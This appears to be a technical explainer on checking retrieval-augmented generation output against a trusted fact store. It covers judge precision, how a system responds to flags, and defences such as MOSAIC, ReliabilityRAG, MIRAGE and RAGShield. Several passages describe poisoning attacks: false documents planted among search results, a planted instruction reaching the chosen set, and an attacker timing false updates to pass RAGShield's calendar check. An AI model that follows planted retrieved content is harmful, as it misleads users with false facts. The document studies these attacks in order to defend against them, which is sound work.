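$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

| Share of statements that contradict the store | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

The judge's precision in its own test was 79.4%, but the published rates imply that at least a third of the pairs in that test were contradictions. The 7% may be too high, because the judge also flagged 30.7% of the claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted. At that rate, precision would fall below 3%.

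The candidate search can prevent many false alarms by keeping unrelated facts away from the judge. If it finds no related fact for 80% of the harmless statements, false flags drop to 224 and precision rises to 27%. A second judge with the same error rates would raise precision from 7% to 35% if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but similar models tend to fail on the same sentences. A record check makes different errors from a language model, so it is a better second check on names and numbers.

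### Responding to a flag

A system can respond to a flag in four ways:

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the statement | The falsehood stays out of the prompt | The model loses a true statement |
| Replace the value with the trusted one | The model reads the right value | The replacement may create a false sentence |
| Insert the statement with a warning | The model may still repeat the falsehood | The model keeps the true statement but may distrust it |
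| Hold the statement for a person | The falsehood stays out of the prompt | The true statement arrives late |

Replacement is risky when the check has missed a difference in scope. If a document correctly gives a limit of 20 bar during a water-pressure test, replacing that number with the store's 15 produces a false statement that was in neither the document nor the store. It is safer to leave the document's wording alone and insert the stored fact as a separate sentence.

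If the system uses a warning, the trusted fact should come before the retrieved statement. In the *MisleadQA* experiments, a false statement misled models much less often when it came after the true one.

At two minutes per flag, reviewing all 1,202 held statements would take 40 hours, mostly spent on harmless ones. The review would take too long for a user waiting for an answer, so for that answer, holding a statement has the same effect as blocking it.

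The choice between blocking and inserting depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the chance that a flag is right, blocking is the better choice when:

$$p\,C_{\text{false}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{lost}}$$

Here *C*<sub>false</sub> is the harm from inserting a false statement and *C*<sub>lost</sub> is the harm from losing a true one. At a precision of 7%, blocking makes sense only if a false statement does at least 13 times as much harm as a lost true one. A wrong pressure limit could easily meet that condition, but a wrong canteen opening time would not. The operator should therefore choose a response for each attribute rather than one for the whole store.

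### Update, reject or review

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, describe MOSAIC, a memory system that chooses its response according to the evidence. When a new fact arrives, MOSAIC fetches the most similar stored facts and has a language model look for conflicts. If it finds one, it has three options:

- Update the stored fact if the new evidence is more authoritative.
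- Reject the new fact if the existing evidence is stronger.
- Flag both for human review.

The researchers inserted 50 errors into clinical guidelines on high blood pressure, such as a wrong target pressure or two incompatible prescribing rules. MOSAIC detected 33 of them (66%), while six other memory systems each detected 2% to 14%. The comparison favours MOSAIC because most memory systems aren't built to look for conflicts, and because MOSAIC and the others ran on different language models. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test, so an operator can't estimate how many of MOSAIC's flags would be right.

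Zhao and colleagues attribute about 60% of the misses to logical contradictions between facts too far apart for the search to connect, and the other 40% to wrong numbers that looked plausible to the judge. These shares are rough, since the researchers counted 5 of the 17 misses (29%) as numerical errors. Still, both explanations match failures seen in other systems.

The "update" option is unsuitable for a trusted store, as are the automatic updates in NeuSymMS and AMA. MOSAIC's updates are also less reliable than its conflict detection. In a separate benchmark, 2.9% of its memory updates contained hallucinated information, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% for six other systems. A trusted-store check should keep only "reject" and "review", and leave updates to the people responsible for the records.

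### When the store has no relevant fact

Recall is measured only on false statements that the store covers. If the store covers 20% of the false statements that a system retrieves, a check with 83.1% recall catches about 17% of the total. A perfect judge would raise this only to 20%, so adding records would help far more than improving the judge.

The operator has to decide whether to pass or hold statements that the store doesn't cover. Passing them lets any false ones through, but holding them quickly becomes unmanageable. If the store covers only 5% of 10,000 statements, reviewers receive the other 9,500.

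A workable compromise is to list the attributes for which the store should be complete. If Delmar keeps a pressure limit for every plant, a "silent" verdict on a pressure limit suggests a missing record, an unknown alias or a failed search, so the system should hold the statement. It can pass silent statements about other attributes, perhaps with a note in the prompt that they are unchecked. This rule also exposes some of the misses caused by aliases.

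### Comparing retrieved documents with each other

Where the store is silent, a system can still check whether the retrieved documents agree. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, propose a method with four steps:

1. A language model answers the user's question separately from each document. The system discards documents that don't contain an answer.
2. An NLI classifier compares every pair of answers and marks the contradictory pairs.
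3. The program finds the largest set of documents with no contradictory pair. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model writes the final answer from that set.

Suppose five documents give Delmar's pressure limit, in rank order, as 15 bar, 25 bar, 15 bar, 1,500 kPa and 25 bar. Since 1,500 kPa equals 15 bar, a classifier that converts units finds three consistent documents and keeps the right limit. If it treats 1,500 kPa as a different value, two documents support 15 bar and two support 25 bar. The system then breaks the tie by rank and chooses 15 bar, but it would choose 25 bar if the first two documents swapped places.

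With a perfect classifier, the method keeps out all false documents as long as fewer than half of the relevant documents are false. This is because the true documents agree with each other and form the largest set, and every false document conflicts with all of them.

For an imperfect classifier, the researchers prove a weaker result. If at most one fifth of the documents are false, the chance that a false one gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The theorem also requires the classifier's false positive rate on pairs of true answers to stay below 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of true documents. That is 6.25% for eight documents and 1.25% for 40, so larger collections need a more accurate classifier.

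The researchers tested the method by planting one document with a false fact among ten search results. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy:

| Questions | False document ranked first: no check | False document ranked first: ReliabilityRAG | False document ranked last: no check | False document ranked last: ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 45.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 76.0% |
| Natural Questions | 58.6% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
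| TriviaQA | 43.4% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 71.0% |

With no false document, the unprotected system scored 77.0% on RealtimeQA and 66.6% on Natural Questions, so the method recovers most of the loss. It works less well when the false document ranks first. In a version that samples from 50 documents, a planted document containing an instruction entered the chosen set for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, compared with 0.8% when it ranked last.

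The majority is also smaller than it may seem with ten documents, because on average only 19% to 31% of the search results, or two or three in ten, contained the true answer word for word. Two or three coordinated false documents could equal them in number, and *PoisonedRAG* planted five per question.

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. The program links sentences from different passages that share many words, and an NLI classifier labels each link as support or contradiction. It then removes sentences that conflict with better-supported ones. It scores sentences mainly by how many others support them, with smaller bonuses for a reputable website and a high search rank. Finally, the program checks whether the remaining sentences are reliable enough to use. If not, the model answers without any retrieved text.

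To test this, GPT-4o-mini rewrote passages to contain factual errors. The scores below combine the precision and recall of factual claims in GPT-4o-mini's long answers and are averaged over four question sets. The last column shows how often the gate rejected the retrieved text.

| Retrieved passages | No check | MIRAGE | Gate rejected the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 85.3 | 87.6 | 12.8% |
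| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 51.4% |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 100% |

Without retrieval, the model scored 75.9, so when every passage was altered, almost all of MIRAGE's advantage came from not using them. That works for public topics the model learned about in training, but a model won't have learned Delmar's pressure limit that way.

The falsehoods in the test were also unusually easy for MIRAGE. GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the errors would seldom agree, but Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that a falsehood can look trustworthy when several sources repeat it.

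The gate's two rules contribute very unequally. One rejects the text only if more than 98% of the links are contradictions, a very lenient limit. The other requires sentences from at least two websites. Removing the website rule lowered the score on fully altered passages by 26.5%, while removing the contradiction rule lowered it by 4.9%. The rewriting prompt banned web addresses, and MIRAGE treats all passages without an address as one unknown source. If the altered passages lost their addresses, the gate may have rejected them for missing addresses rather than for being false.

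### When the trusted fact is wrong

An error in the store makes the check support false statements and flag true ones. If someone types Delmar's limit as 25 bar, the check will support statement (j), "The limit is 25 bar", and flag (i), "The limit is 1,500 kPa", which is true. A system that replaces flagged values would then change 1,500 kPa to 25 bar in every document that mentions the limit.

Patil tested this by tampering with the sources behind RAGShield's registry, which the program uses to look up tax and benefit amounts:

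| Sources with false amounts | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| None of three | 83.3% |
| One of three | 83.3% |
| Two of three | 87.5% |
| All three | 45.8% |

One bad source does no measurable harm because the other two outnumber it. The slight rise with two bad sources is misleading because sources that disagree trigger more flags, and Patil notes that the program may then flag the correct amount instead of the false one. The paper doesn't report how many true amounts the program flags at each level of tampering, which would also be useful to measure.

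Voting helps only if the sources are independent. If three documents copy an amount from the same press release, an error in the release appears in all three. A trusted store with one approved record per fact has no vote, so its accuracy depends on whoever maintains the record.

Outdated values can enter a store without any attack. Patil's end-to-end test lists $18,000 as the correct annual exclusion for gifts and treats $19,000 as the attacker's value. *IRS releases tax inflation adjustments for tax year 2025* (IRS, 2024) lists $18,000 for 2024 and $19,000 for 2025. The test also gives the maximum earned income tax credit for a family with three or more children as $7,430. The official amounts are $7,830 for 2024 and $8,046 for 2025, so the list of correct answers as a whole matches neither tax year.

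### A true change at the wrong time

RAGShield's calendar of permitted changes is meant to catch false updates that get past the registry. In the calendar, new tax amounts are announced in October or November and take effect on 1 January. Social Security benefits and Medicare premiums also change on 1 January, and new poverty guidelines appear in January or February. The program flags every change outside these windows but none inside them, so an attacker can get past this check by waiting until October.

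Patil reports 100% accuracy for the calendar on eight tests, but it would have failed on a real change in 2025. On 22 October 2024, the IRS announced a standard deduction of $15,000 for single filers for tax year 2025. That date was within the usual window of October or November, which CBS News' *IRS releases income tax brackets and standard deductions for 2026* also gives.

On 4 July 2025, a new law raised the deduction to $15,750 for the same tax year, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. The IRS (2025) confirmed the new amount on 9 October 2025, when it announced a deduction of $16,100 for 2026.

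A strict check would have rejected the true figure because the amount differed from the stored $15,000 and July was outside the permitted window. Both errors would have come from assuming that the amount announced in October would last all year, whereas Patil's formula for combining the two checks treats them as independent. The size of the change would not have distinguished it from an attack either, since the real increase of $750 lies between the $500 and $1,000 changes that Patil used as attacks.

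RAGShield sends unexpected registry updates to a person, who could have approved the new deduction. But it replaces flagged passages automatically, so it would have kept giving users the old amount until that person approved the update. A single filer in the 22% tax bracket who claimed $15,000 instead of $15,750 would have paid $165 too much.

Checking more sources would not have solved the problem at first, because documents published before July agreed on $15,000. The IRS still has its October 2024 announcement online, with a notice at the top that it may not reflect current law. If software splits the page into passages, the one with the $15,000 figure may not include that notice. A calendar can therefore help decide which changes a person should review first, but it shouldn't be used to judge which ones are false.

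### What each record needs

A record needs enough information for software to compare it correctly and for a person to correct it. The table shows what this could look like for the deduction and for Delmar's pressure limit, with some details invented for Delmar:

| Field | Standard deduction | Delmar's pressure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases | "Basic standard deduction" | "Maximum operating pressure" |
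| Scope | Single filers | Normal operation |
| Value and unit | 15,750 US dollars | 15 bar above the surrounding air |
| Period when it applies | Tax year 2025 | Until the next inspection |
| Period when the store lists it | From 4 July 2025 | From the last inspection |
| Source | The law signed on 4 July 2025 | Inspection certificate |
| Who may change it | Tax editor, after reading the law or an official notice | Safety engineer, with a second signature |

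The deduction needs two sets of dates, one for the tax year it covers and one for when the record was current, because the July law applied to the whole tax year. The earlier record also covered tax year 2025, but the store should list it as current only from 22 October 2024 to 3 July 2025. Keeping the old version lets an operator explain why the system gave $15,000 in May. RAGShield's registry has a similar history table that records each change and whether it was authorised.

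An end date also prevents some false alarms. Once a record expires, the check should return "silent" until somebody renews the record, instead of flagging every newer value. An end date would not have helped in July 2025, because the $15,000 record was still months from expiring.

An operator can catch a change like that one by counting the flags for each record. If several sources start giving the same new value, the record may be out of date, and someone should check it against the original source. Coordinated false documents could produce the same pattern, so the count should only start a review.
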